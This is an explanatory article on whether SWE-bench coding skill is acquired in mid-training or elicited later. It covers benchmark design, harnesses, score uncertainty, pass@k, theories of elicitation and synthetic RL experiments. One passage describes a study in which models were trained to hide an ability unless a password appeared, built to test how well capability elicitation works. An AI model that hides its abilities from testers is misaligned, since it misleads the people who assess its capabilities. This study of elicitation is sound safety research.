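# Is agentic coding ability on SWE-bench acquired in mid-training or elicited later, and what can benchmark scores show?

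## What SWE-bench tests and how a coding model is trained

SWE-bench measures how well language models repair real software. Each task is a problem reported in an open-source project, and a model passes if its change to the code makes the project's tests pass. The best model of 2023 passed about 2% of the tasks. By September 2026, the top score on a screened subset was 97%.

Developers train coding models in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a large body of text and code. Mid-training continues this on material chosen for particular skills. In post-training, developers train the model to imitate examples of finished work and reward its own successful attempts. Researchers disagree about which stage produces the ability that SWE-bench measures. Some think a model can already repair software by the end of mid-training and post-training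 only elicits that ability, while others think post-training adds skill the model lacked.

Whether agentic coding ability is acquired in mid-training or elicited later affects how developers spend their money, since each stage needs different data. It also affects safety testing. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) lists the benchmark among the company's measures of how far a model can act on its own. If a little tuning can bring out an ability that a partly trained model already has, testers will want to look for it before the tuning.

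### From a closed issue to a graded task

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, started from about 90,000 pull requests in 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site that hosts open-source code. A pull request is a proposed change to a project, often made to resolve an issue, which is a public bug report or feature request. They kept pull requests that had been merged, resolved an issue and changed the project's tests, which left 11,407 candidates. They then ran each candidate's tests on the code before and after the human-written fix. They dropped candidates that failed to install or had no test that went from failing to passing, leaving 2,294 tasks.

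Fail-to-pass tests, which fail before the human fix and pass after it, check whether the issue is fixed. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the human fix, and they catch damage elsewhere in the code. A typical task has 51 pass-to-pass tests and one fail-to-pass test, so often only a single test checks the repair itself.

A model receives the issue text and the repository as it stood before the fix. It does not receive the grading tests or the gold patch, which is the human developer's fix. The average repository has 438,000 lines in about 3,000 files. The median gold patch changes around 15 lines, usually in one function, so much of the work is finding where to make the change.

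The task django__django-11451 shows how this goes. Django is a Python framework for building websites, and its function `ModelBackend.authenticate()` checks a username and password. Aymeric Augustin's ticket *ModelBackend.authenticate() shouldn't make a database query when username is None* described what happens on a site that offers a second way to log in. The function runs without a username or password, searches the database for a user with no name, finds nobody, and then runs the password hasher, an expensive calculation, for no purpose. Augustin also proposed the remedy, a two-line early exit:

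```python
if username is None or password is None:
    return
```

Django's ticket log links the report to pull request 11451, which gives the task its number. The gold patch consists of those two lines in `django/contrib/auth/backends.py`, placed after an existing step where the function looks for a missing username under another label, such as an email address.

SWE-bench's grading program checks out the old code, installs it, adds the test changes from the original pull request, applies the model's patch and runs the tests. If the patch doesn't apply, the program tries once to fix its formatting and gives a zero if that fails. The fail-to-pass test here is almost certainly one in Debian's copy of *test_auth_backends.py*, a Django test file from a later release. It calls the function with no credentials, with only a username and with only a password, and passes if Django makes no database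 queries and no hasher calls. The same file has a test for users who log in by email. A model that put Augustin's two lines at the top of the function would pass the first test but fail the second, because an email user has no username yet at that point.

A model resolves a task only if every listed test passes. A missing test counts as a failure, and there is no partial credit. The resolve rate is the share of tasks resolved. This all-or-nothing grading loses much of the information that could help show where an ability comes from, because a model that finds the right function but gets one line wrong scores the same as a model that writes gibberish. In the 2023 experiments, only 43% of the patches from Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, could be applied to the code at all.

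### Verified and Pro

Some of the original tasks were close to impossible because the issue text left out something that the tests required. In 2024 OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three reviewers for each, and dropped any task in which even one reviewer found a serious fault in the description or the fail-to-pass tests. This removed more than two-thirds of them. From the remaining 540 or so, OpenAI kept as many of the long tasks as it could and drew the rest at random to make up the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. With the same harness, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 16% on the full benchmark and 33.2% on Verified. Part of the increase may come from an easier mix of tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if broken tasks had been removed. Later audits found flawed tests in Verified too.

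The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified are a narrow sample of software engineering. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) found that nearly half the tasks come from Django alone and over 80% from five projects. Bug fixes make up 87%. OpenAI's reviewers estimated that an engineer who knew the code would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of the tasks, between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%, and more than four hours for only three tasks. The gold patches change an average of 5 lines for tasks estimated at under 15 minutes, 14 lines for those between 15 minutes and an hour, and 50 lines for those between one and four hours.

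The time estimates look optimistic. Brand and Denain report that when METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had engineers do four of the "under 15 minutes" tasks, they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Four tasks are too few to settle much, though, and both the time labels and the number of lines changed suggest that the repairs are small. Half the issues date from 2020 or earlier and come from public projects that were very probably in models' training data, so contamination is an ongoing concern.

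Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) designed *SWE-Bench Pro* to be a harder and cleaner test. Its 1,865 tasks come from 41 projects in several programming languages. The team published 731, held back 858 to check for overfitting later, and took the remaining 276 from the private code of startups. They excluded trivial edits. The average gold patch changes 107.4 lines across 4.1 files, whereas METR (2026) found an average of about 17 lines in a sample of Verified patches. The public and held-back projects carry copyleft licences, which the team expected to discourage companies from training on them.

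Pro also gives the model more help. People rewrote each issue, added a list of requirements and supplied any function or class names the tests call for. A Pro score therefore depends more on carrying out a specified change and less on guessing what a vague report meant. In September 2025, the highest scores were 43.6% on the public tasks and 17.8% on the startup code.

*SWE-at-Scale* (2026) lists further successors, including SWE-rebench, which is continually updated with new tasks from GitHub, and DeepSWE, which has 113 newly written tasks. *SWE-Replay* (2026) also uses SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 tasks in nine programming languages. However, most of the training experiments on acquisition report scores on SWE-bench Verified.

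### Agents and fixed workflows

A language model only produces text. To repair a repository it needs a harness, a program that passes its commands to a computer and returns the results. *daVinci-Dev* (2026), a study of mid-training for software work, sets out the usual loop: the agent locates the relevant files, reads them, edits, runs tests, and revises in the light of what comes back. In symbols, the model with parameters $\theta$ picks its action at step $t$ as

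$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(a \mid h_{t-1}, q)$$

where $q$ is the issue text and $h_{t-1}$ is the record of all earlier actions and the computer's responses to them. The full record of a run is its trajectory. The tests that an agent runs along the way are the project's existing ones and any it writes for itself, since the grading tests stay out of reach.

On the Django task, an agent might search for `authenticate`, open the file, add the early exit, run the login tests, find that the email test fails and move the two lines down. The harness doesn't prescribe that order, so the agent has to decide what to look at, detect when something has gone wrong and decide when to stop.

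Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, asked whether models needed this freedom. Their program takes every issue through the same three phases, and the model never chooses the next step. In localisation, the model picks suspicious files from the project's directory tree, a text-similarity search adds more, and the model narrows these to classes and functions, then to places to edit. In repair, it writes several candidate patches. In validation, it writes tests that reproduce the bug, and the program runs these along with the project's existing tests, ranks the candidates and submits one. Agentless resolved 32% of SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset, more than any open-source agent at the time, at a cost of 70 cents an issue.

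*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) still uses a simplified version of Agentless and applies reinforcement learning only to the patch-writing step. But Deng and colleagues found that Agentless performed poorly on edits across several files, and they ran their SWE-bench Pro evaluation with an agent.

A fixed workflow such as Agentless tests whether a model can find a bug and write the fix when the planning is done for it, while an agent set-up tests whether the model can manage the whole job. If a round of training raises the agent score but not the Agentless score, this suggests that the model learned to run the agent loop and could already write the patches. Reporting a SWE-bench score without naming the harness hides this distinction, and the choice of harness also has a sizeable effect on the score itself.

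### The training stages and their data

Pretraining data for code consists mostly of finished work, such as source files, merged changes and documentation, and contains little about how developers produced it. *daVinci-Dev* calls this a distribution mismatch, because an agent works through a sequence of searches, error messages and second attempts that static files do not record.

Mid-training can narrow the gap. Earlier recipes split the job into separate exercises, one for finding the file and another for editing it. *daVinci-Dev* instead turned each of about ten million pull requests into a single document that roughly follows the order of the work: the issue (if there was one), the full contents of the files that needed changing, and then the edits, commit by commit. A second language model wrote summaries and expanded terse commit messages. The resulting dataset has 68.6 billion tokens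 and excludes every pull request from the projects that appear in SWE-bench Verified.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses far less data, chosen more carefully. For agents, the examples are usually successful trajectories, and the model learns to reproduce the actions in them. Jimenez and colleagues used an early, simpler form of SFT in the 2023 paper. They found that CodeLlama, an open model for code, mostly answered SWE-bench prompts with placeholders or unrelated code, so they fine-tuned it on about 10,000 issues paired with their gold patches, from projects outside the benchmark, and called the result SWE-Llama. Given exactly the files that needed editing, the larger version resolved 3.97% of the tasks, close to Claude 2's 4.8%. Given files from an ordinary text search, it resolved only 0.70%, probably because it had been trained to edit every file it was given.

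After training on ten thousand examples, a model that had produced no usable answers performed about as well as a leading commercial system. The examples may have taught it to repair code, or they may just as well have taught it to reply in patch format. The scores are consistent with both explanations, so they don't settle whether the model acquired the ability during this training or already had it.

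Reinforcement learning (RL) trains the model without worked examples. The model attempts tasks in a working copy of a project, the tests run, and training makes the actions in successful attempts more likely. This requires projects that a machine can install and test automatically, which are scarce compared with pull requests. The model must also succeed at some tasks so that there are successes to reward. *daVinci-Dev* argues that post-training depends on the abilities the model already has, and that some of the reasoning an agent needs may be out of reach for post-training alone. This is one side of the dispute, and it comes from a paper that recommends a mid-training recipe.

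The training stages are less distinct than their names suggest. Besides pull requests, the *daVinci-Dev* mid-training mix includes 3.1 billion tokens of real agent trajectories, some of them failures, with real test output. Other teams use this kind of data for SFT. A gain reported from mid-training therefore can't be attributed to the stage itself without checking the data, because the model may already have been trained on examples of agents at work.

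### Scores from 2023 to 2026

Claude 2 scored 1.96% in 2023 with a basic set-up in which a text search picked some files and the model had one chance to write a patch. By August 2024, the best agents resolved 20% of the full benchmark. On Verified, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) puts the best result at 74.9% in the summer of 2025 and 80.9% six months later, and says the company has stopped reporting the score. *SLR-Eval* (2026), which introduces a software design benchmark, reports 97% by September 2026, citing the evaluation company Vals AI.

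As of 1 September 2026, Claude Opus 5 leads Vals AI's SWE-bench Verified leaderboard with 97.0%, ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 at 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%. Vals AI now treats the benchmark as saturated and no longer runs new models on it.

These milestones mix different task sets and harnesses, so the slope between any two of them is rough. Vals AI offers a better like-for-like view because it runs nearly all its entries through mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness whose only tool is the command line. The SWE-bench site uses the same harness for a leaderboard meant to compare models directly. The Vals AI results for two models of 2025 and the current leader, split by the reviewers' time estimates, look like this:

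| Estimated time for an engineer | Tasks | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 73% | 84% | 98% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 | 48% | 65% | 97% |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 14% | 26% | 90% |
| Over 4 hours | 3 | 0% | 33% | 100% |
| All tasks | 500 | 54.4% | 69.0% | 97.0% |

More than half of the tasks that separate GPT-5 from Claude Opus 5 are in the 15-minute-to-one-hour band. Leaving aside the top band, which has only three tasks, the share of tasks solved rises most in the one-to-four-hour band, from about a quarter to nine in ten. These results don't show which training stage produced the gains, because the three models differ in many ways at once and their makers publish little about the training data.

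### How precise a score is

A resolve rate comes from a limited number of tasks, and another 500 of the same kind would give a somewhat different figure. If a model resolves a share $p$ of $n$ tasks, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At $p = 0.5$ and $n = 500$, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points, so a 95% interval is about ±4.4 points. The error shrinks as scores approach 0% or 100%, and is about 0.8 points at 97%. It is larger on subsets because they have fewer tasks. For a model scoring 50% on the 42 tasks in the one-to-four-hour band, it is nearly 8 points.

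Studies of training usually care about a difference, say between a model with a certain mid-training stage and one without. If each model had its own random set of 500 tasks and scored near 50%, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.2 points, and a gain of 4 points would be hard to tell from luck. In practice both models attempt the same tasks, and that helps a great deal. Tasks that both solve or both fail drop out of the comparison. Let $b$ be the share that only the new model solves and $c$ the share that only the old one solves. The gain is $b - c$, and its standard error is

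$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose the old model resolves 50% and the new one 54%, with $b = 7\%$ and $c = 3\%$. The standard error falls to 1.4 points, which puts the 4-point gain nearly three standard errors from zero. If the two models disagree on more tasks, with $b = 12\%$ and $c = 8\%$, the standard error is 2.0 points and the evidence for a gain is much weaker. Calculating this requires task-by-task results for both models on the same tasks, and reports can differ in which tasks they cover. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, for instance, reports on 484 of the 500.

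At the top of the Vals AI table, Claude Opus 5 leads DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 by three tasks, a gap that could be due to chance. Even if the two models differed on only those three tasks, equally able models would show a gap this large one time in four.

These formulas leave out two sources of error. First, nearly half the tasks come from Django, so a model that knows Django well does better on many of them together. The uncertainty about its performance on Python projects in general is therefore larger than these formulas give. Second, training is partly random. Two copies of a model trained on the same data in different random orders will score differently, and adding more tasks can't show by how much. Only repeated training runs can measure this variation, and at the scale of mid-training a second run costs about as much as the first.

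## What "acquired" and "elicited" mean and how they could be told apart

A model acquires an ability in a training stage if it lacked the ability in usable form before that stage. A stage elicits an ability if it only gets the model to show what it could already do. Much of the dispute about SWE-bench depends on choices about what counts as "usable" and as already having an ability. Suppose a model fixes a Django login bug once in 200 attempts before reinforcement learning and every time afterwards. One researcher will say that reinforcement learning elicited a skill, and another that one success in 200 was not yet a skill.

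### The positions

The elicitation view is older than coding agents. *LIMA* (2023), a study of turning a pretrained model into a chat assistant, proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis: a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and later training teaches it which format to use with users. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for that later training, and *LIMA* used only 1,000. The hypothesis concerned chat, where style matters a great deal, so it applies to software repair only by analogy.

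Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that RL helps a model find correct solutions more often, but that the model could already produce those solutions, since models without the RL stage catch up when both get enough attempts. This claim is only about what RL adds to the model it starts from. In their maths experiments that model is mostly a pretrained one, but in their coding experiments it has already been through instruction tuning or distillation, which means training on a stronger model's outputs. They think distillation can add new reasoning patterns, and they suggest that multi-turn interaction with an environment could help RL go further. SWE-bench agents are often trained with both, so the argument may not apply to them even if it is right about maths.

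Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, trained small models from scratch on known mixtures of maths datasets, each with a recognisable format. RL quickly pushed the models towards a single format from the mixture, usually the one that gave the most correct answers. In one run the model settled on a less accurate format, and overall accuracy fell. This is amplification in a fairly literal sense. But RL also raised the accuracy of a model that had seen only one of these datasets, so choosing between formats can't explain all of RL's effect.

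On the other side, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argue that RL builds new skills out of old ones. They define a new skill as a reasoning strategy that solves previously unsolvable problems by systematically combining abilities the model already has. By this definition, a model that can apply the functions f and g separately, but not one after the other, learns a new skill when RL teaches it the combination. Their experiments on text-manipulating functions support their argument, and *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reports a similar result for chains of symbol-rewriting rules. Yuan and colleagues still assume that earlier training supplies the separate skills. They disagree with Yue's team about whether a combination of existing skills counts as a new skill, and whether RL produces such combinations.

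*daVinci-Dev* argues that an agent's central skill is coordinating its searches, edits and tests, and that mid-training should teach this skill because runnable projects for post-training are scarce. This fits well with Yue and colleagues' position, because if RL only amplifies abilities, the model must acquire them earlier. It fits less well with Yuan and colleagues' finding that RL can teach the coordination.

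### Success under many attempts

One way to check whether a model already had an ability is to let it try many times. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ independent attempts at a task succeeds. If a model makes $n$ attempts and $c$ of them succeed, the unbiased estimate for any $k$ up to $n$ is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The denominator counts the ways to pick $k$ attempts out of $n$, and the numerator counts the ways to pick $k$ failed attempts. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) credits the estimator to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). The more obvious formula, $1-(1-c/n)^k$, underestimates pass@$k$ on average. With one success in 256 attempts, it gives a pass@64 of 22%, while the unbiased estimate is 25%.

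Suppose a model succeeds on 0.5% of its attempts at a task. Its pass@1 is 0.5%, its pass@64 is $1-0.995^{64}$, or about 27%, and its pass@256 is about 72%, so how capable it looks depends heavily on the number of attempts. There is a 28% chance that all 256 attempts fail, which would make the estimated pass@$k$ zero for every $k$. Even then, the true success rate could be as high as 1.2% (the upper end of a 95% interval).

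Averages over a benchmark can mislead too. A model that solves each of 500 tasks on 0.5% of attempts has a benchmark pass@1 of 0.5% and a pass@256 of 72%. A model that solves five of those tasks half the time and never solves the rest has the same pass@1, but a pass@256 of only 1%. Yuan and colleagues warn of a related "reranking illusion", in which a benchmark of mixed difficulty hides real gains on hard problems among easy ones that the base model could already solve. Reporting results for each task, or at least for each level of difficulty, largely avoids these problems.

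Yue and colleagues concede that even random tokens would produce a correct answer by luck if $k$, the number of attempts, were astronomically large, and they base their argument on 128 to 1,024 attempts, which are feasible to run. They also checked some of the maths reasoning by hand, because a model can guess a numerical answer. They consider guessing much less of a problem for code that has to pass unit tests. That is probably true of SWE-bench as well, although a task with a single fail-to-pass test protects less against guessing than one with many.

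For agents, Zhai and colleagues define pass@(k,T), the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds when each run allows $T$ rounds of interaction. Some tasks can't be done in one round however often the model tries, because the second action depends on the result of the first. For example, an agent may have to read a file before it knows what to edit. A pass@k score on SWE-bench therefore means little unless $T$ is also reported, since a low score may only show that the runs were too short.

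### Success after very little training

If a few examples bring out an ability, the examples probably didn't contain all of it. *Bits That Count* reports that when a model already has an ability, a few bits of information from a single example are often enough to reach much of its maximum performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the gain from full fine-tuning.

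Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, turn "very little" into a quantity. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they define

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

This is the length in bits of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the target score when it can use the model. The program may contain a prompt, compressed training examples or a small change to the weights. On a set of school maths problems, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the largest model's score to 72.2%. Half a kilobyte is too small to hold a course in arithmetic, so most of the skill must have been in the model already.

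The measure counts only the finished program, though, and not the data and search used to find it. A short prompt chosen after many trials on thousands of problems therefore scores the same as one of the same length that someone wrote on the first try. The estimates are also upper limits, because there may be a shorter program that nobody has found. These experiments covered maths, translation and instruction following, which need far fewer dependent steps than repairing a repository.

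Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure instead how much a model absorbs from its training examples. Their quantity, the excess description length, is

$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)\right]$$

Here $\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i)$ is the model's prediction error on example $i$ just before it trains on that example, and $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the finished model's average error on new examples. The sum is large if the model starts out badly and takes many examples to improve. Donoway and colleagues expect elicitation to produce a small total and a per-example value that falls steadily as the dataset grows. They expect teaching to produce a large total and a per-example value that may rise for a while, because a model often needs several pieces of a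 skill before any of them helps.

A single example can matter a lot without teaching a model much. Asked "What is 2 + 2?", a model might answer "4" or "a simple addition problem", and one example shows which is wanted. Learning the expected format causes similarly fast early progress, so Donoway and colleagues advise scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer. That would be hard for a software agent, because the choice of which file to open and the syntax for opening it are in the same line of the trajectory. Their analysis covers only supervised fine-tuning, and they say RL would need further work.

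### Success on the component skills

A third approach breaks the task into parts and tests each one separately. For a software repair, a tester could ask the model to pick the faulty function from a list, write the fix when told where it goes, or explain a failing test. A model that passes all of these tests has the component skills of a repair.

A model that has learned skills separately may still be unable to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025), a study of mathematical reasoning, found that models which did well on two skills separately mostly failed on problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) describes the same difficulty for agents that use tools. Learning individual calls is easier than learning to arrange them so that the output of one determines the next. Researchers disagree about whether RL can teach this from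 nothing. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that RL extended a skill at combining steps only when earlier fine-tuning had included some examples of it, a result the paper describes as in tension with Yuan and colleagues' findings.

Errors at individual steps also compound. Suppose a repair takes 20 steps and the model never recovers from a mistake. If it gets each step right 77% of the time, it completes the repair in about 0.5% of attempts, and raising that to 95% per step brings completion to about 36%. Real agents recover from some mistakes, so this example overstates the effect, but it shows how a moderate improvement in skills the model already had can look like a new ability on a benchmark with all-or-nothing grading.

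Any list of the skills a repair needs is a guess. A model may make the repair using different skills, or it may use a skill in context that it fails to show in an isolated test.

### Qu's state space

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) argues that we can't answer whether RL creates new capabilities without first specifying what the base model could do on the task in question. "Base model" here means the model just before post-training, so it may already have been through mid-training. Qu assesses it with two measurements, one based on repeated sampling and the other on tests of component skills. The first, full-solution support, is whether the model produces complete correct solutions often enough to find them in a feasible number of attempts, and pass@k at the largest feasible $k$ estimates it. The second, primitive coverage, is whether the model can carry out each component skill when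 told what to do. Qu scores it by the weakest skill, since one unreliable step can block the whole solution.

| | Complete solutions rare or absent | Complete solutions within reach |
|---|---|---|
| **Component skills reliable** | Composition-limited | Amplification |
| **Component skills missing or unreliable** | Acquisition-limited | Mismatch |

In the amplification regime, RL increases how often the model produces solutions it can already find. Pass@1 should rise a lot and pass@k at large $k$ only a little, as Yue and colleagues describe. In the composition-limited regime, the model has the necessary skills but rarely combines them. If RL succeeds, both scores should rise, but it may fail because a model that never completes a solution gets no reward. Such a model may first need worked examples of whole solutions or rewards for partial progress. In the acquisition-limited regime, at least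 one necessary skill is missing or unreliable, and Qu recommends mid-training, supervised fine-tuning or distillation before or alongside RL.

The mismatch cell holds models that solve the task but fail the tests of its supposed parts. Qu treats this as a sign that something is wrong with the measurement. The model may be solving the task in a way the tester didn't think of, or the tests of the parts may be badly built. The model may also be using a shortcut or have memorised the answer, in which case its success should transfer poorly to new tasks. Memorisation is a real possibility for SWE-bench, because its issues and fixes have been public for years. A model that writes the gold patch for an issue but can't say what the surrounding function does would fall in this cell.

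To see where a model gets stuck, Qu proposes giving it the first $t$ steps of a correct solution and measuring how often it finishes. If $H(t)$ is that success rate, the composition gap is

$$G(t) = H(t) - H(0)$$

A large gap means the model can continue a solution it couldn't have reached alone. SWE-Llama provides a rough version of this comparison, since it did much better when given the right files than when given files from a text search. That suggests it had trouble finding the files, though some of the gap probably comes from its habit of editing every file it was given.

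Qu's framework is more useful for sorting hypotheses than as a finished measurement tool. Qu tested it on small models and artificial tasks, where the parts of a solution are known exactly, and offers no principled way to set the thresholds between regimes. The experiments also don't establish that testing the component skills predicts anything beyond what full-solution support predicts. In some of them, models failed the isolated test for an operation but used it correctly in a complete solution.

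### The coverage principle

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, give a theoretical reason why full-solution support should matter, and why next-token training should produce it. They compare a model $\hat\pi$ with a distribution $\pi$ of responses, such as the one behind the training data, and define the coverage profile as

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi \parallel \hat\pi) = \Pr_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

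This is the share of responses $y$ drawn from $\pi$ to which the model gives at most $1/N$ of the probability that $\pi$ gives them, so lower is better. If $\pi$ produces a certain repair one time in ten and the model produces it one time in 2,000, the ratio of the two probabilities is 200, so the repair counts as missed at $N=64$ but covered at $N=256$.

Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling to work, where a model makes $N$ attempts and a scorer keeps the best. They also show that next-token prediction tends to improve coverage, even where the usual training loss predicts coverage poorly. The improvement helps only if the data contain good responses, and ordinary pretraining data contain few whole repair processes. If the principle carries over to agents, mid-training on such processes should put some probability on complete trajectories,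 which is what *daVinci-Dev* aims for.

The proof doesn't extend to RL. Chen and colleagues say only that some form of coverage is "thought to be necessary" for methods such as GRPO, a common RL algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task and learns from the differences. With groups of eight attempts, the number Zhai and colleagues used, a model that succeeds 0.5% of the time has at least one success in only 4% of groups. In the other 96%, every attempt fails, so a pass-or-fail reward gives the algorithm no differences to learn from. Nobody can measure the coverage profile directly for an ordinary training corpus, because the formula needs the true distribution behind the data, so pass@k is the practical substitute.

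### What a near-zero SWE-bench score can mean

Suppose a model that has had no agent training resolves only one of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. It may not know how to repair software. It may know how, but write its commands in a form the harness can't parse. Or it may make a sensible first edit and stop, without running a test or reacting to an error. All three produce the same score. Donoway and colleagues make the general point that a latent ability and an absent one can look identical before training.

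Format is a serious obstacle for models of this kind. Yue and colleagues note that base models often give unformatted or nonsensical replies when the prompt has no worked examples, though with enough samples some replies are well formed and correct. A maths problem needs only one well-formed reply, but an agent needs dozens in a row. If 95% of a model's replies contain a valid command and the harness stops at the first bad one, the model gets through 50 turns in only 8% of runs, so a model that could otherwise repair half the tasks would score about 4%. Many harnesses let the model try again after a bad command, which is one reason the same model can score very differently in different harnesses.

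Changing the set-up can help separate the explanations. A few sample commands in the prompt show the model the expected format. A fixed workflow such as Agentless removes most of the tool use. A harness that rejects a submission until the model has run the tests makes the model keep working. If the score jumps after any of these changes, the model probably had much of the skill already.

If the score doesn't jump, we can conclude much less. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained models to show an ability only when the prompt contained a password, then used them to check how well elicitation methods work. A tester without the password could easily conclude that such a model lacked the ability. A tester who hasn't found the right prompt for an ordinary base model is in much the same position, even though that model wasn't trained to conceal anything.

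Persistence is the hardest of the three to classify. A supporter of the superficial alignment hypothesis could call it a habit, since the model can already read an error message and edit a file. *daVinci-Dev* treats responding to feedback as a central part of what an agent has to learn. Benchmark scores won't resolve this because the two sides disagree about what the ability is.

### A difference of kind or of cost

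Zhai and colleagues count RL as expanding a model's abilities only if the trained model solves a problem that the base model can't solve with any number of attempts. Taken literally, this definition would exclude almost everything, because a language model normally gives every token some probability, however small, and so would eventually write any patch if it had unlimited attempts. In practice Zhai and colleagues stop at 64 attempts, so whether an ability counts as new depends on that limit.

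Donoway and colleagues make a better case that acquiring and eliciting a skill differ in kind, because they look at how learning proceeds instead of relying on a cut-off. If the information a model absorbs per example first rises and then falls, training is probably doing something other than unlocking an existing skill. This test may work well for a single skill such as multiplication. But repairing software draws on many skills, some reliable in a given base model and others unreliable or absent, and the learning curve would blend them all. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found no principled point at which adaptation stops being superficial, and report the whole trade-off between program length and score.

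For SWE-bench as a whole, then, ability can't be classed simply as acquired or elicited. But we can measure how many attempts, how many training examples or how much computing time a given starting model needs to reach a given resolve rate. These amounts can differ enormously even within Qu's amplification regime, which includes both a solution that turns up once in five attempts and one that turns up once in 100,000. At 70 cents an attempt, roughly what Agentless cost per issue in 2024, one success would cost an average of $3.50 in the first case and $70,000 in the second. Calling both of them elicitation is defensible in theory but not much use to a developer, or to a safety tester who wants to know what someone with a small budget could bring out of a model.

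The distinction still holds at the extremes. If a short prompt takes a model from 1% to 50%, the prompt elicited the ability. If a model fails thousands of attempts with every harness and improves only after training on billions of tokens of new data, then for practical purposes it acquired the ability from those data. Between these cases, RL sets a rough practical boundary, because it needs some successes to learn from. A mid-training stage that raises a model's success rate from one in 100,000 to one in 50 may barely change its benchmark score, yet it can determine whether RL works at all. The boundary depends on the compute budget, because a developer who can run a thousand attempts per task can start RL from a weaker model than one who can run only eight.

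## Controlled experiments on synthetic tasks

Outsiders can't easily use a commercial coding model to test whether RL works when the model almost never succeeds at first, because they don't know what it learned before RL. Some researchers therefore invent small artificial tasks and do the earlier training themselves. They can teach a model the parts of a task without showing it the whole task, then see what RL adds.

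### Two operations and their combinations

Qu's task uses five-digit strings and two operations. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit and drops any carry. Applying F to 48213 gives 82134, and applying G to that gives 12134. Each problem is a sequence of two to four operations that includes both F and G, and a program checks the string after every step.

Qu prepared several versions of three small models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B and Google's Gemma-3-1B. Qu trained M1 only on F, and M2 on both F and G but never on problems that mixed them. Further versions of each were also trained on 100 or 300 worked examples of mixed sequences. Every version then went through the same RL, which rewarded only fully correct solutions. The table gives pass@1 on 150 held-out problems before and after RL, with the post-RL figure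 averaged over three runs.

| Training before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 (F only) | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| M1 + 100 mixed examples | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| M1 + 300 mixed examples | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| M2 (F and G separately) | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| M2 + 100 mixed examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
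| M2 + 300 mixed examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

All three M2 models carried out each operation almost perfectly on its own, yet none solved any held-out problem in 9,600 attempts (64 per problem). RL then failed to improve the two Qwen models. After training on 100 mixed examples, the same two models succeeded on about 5% of attempts, which gave RL successes to reinforce. RL also raised Qwen3's pass@64 from 18% to 48%, so it helped the model solve new problems as well as making it more reliable on those it could already solve.

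Gemma's M2 seems to be an exception, since RL raised its score from zero to 47.6%. Qu later checked the training logs and found that before RL the model had solved 6 of the 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 attempts each. If it solved each of those six only once, its success rate was about one in 21,000 attempts. At that rate, 9,600 attempts on the held-out problems would produce no successes about 64% of the time, so the zero in the table is unsurprising. However, this explanation came after the result, and it would be more convincing alongside the same count for the Qwen models.

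Luck may also have affected the result. After RL, Gemma's pass@64 was 50.0%, barely above its pass@1, so it solved a given problem either nearly every time or almost never. RL may have worked in only some of the three runs, or each run may have learned only some kinds of sequence.

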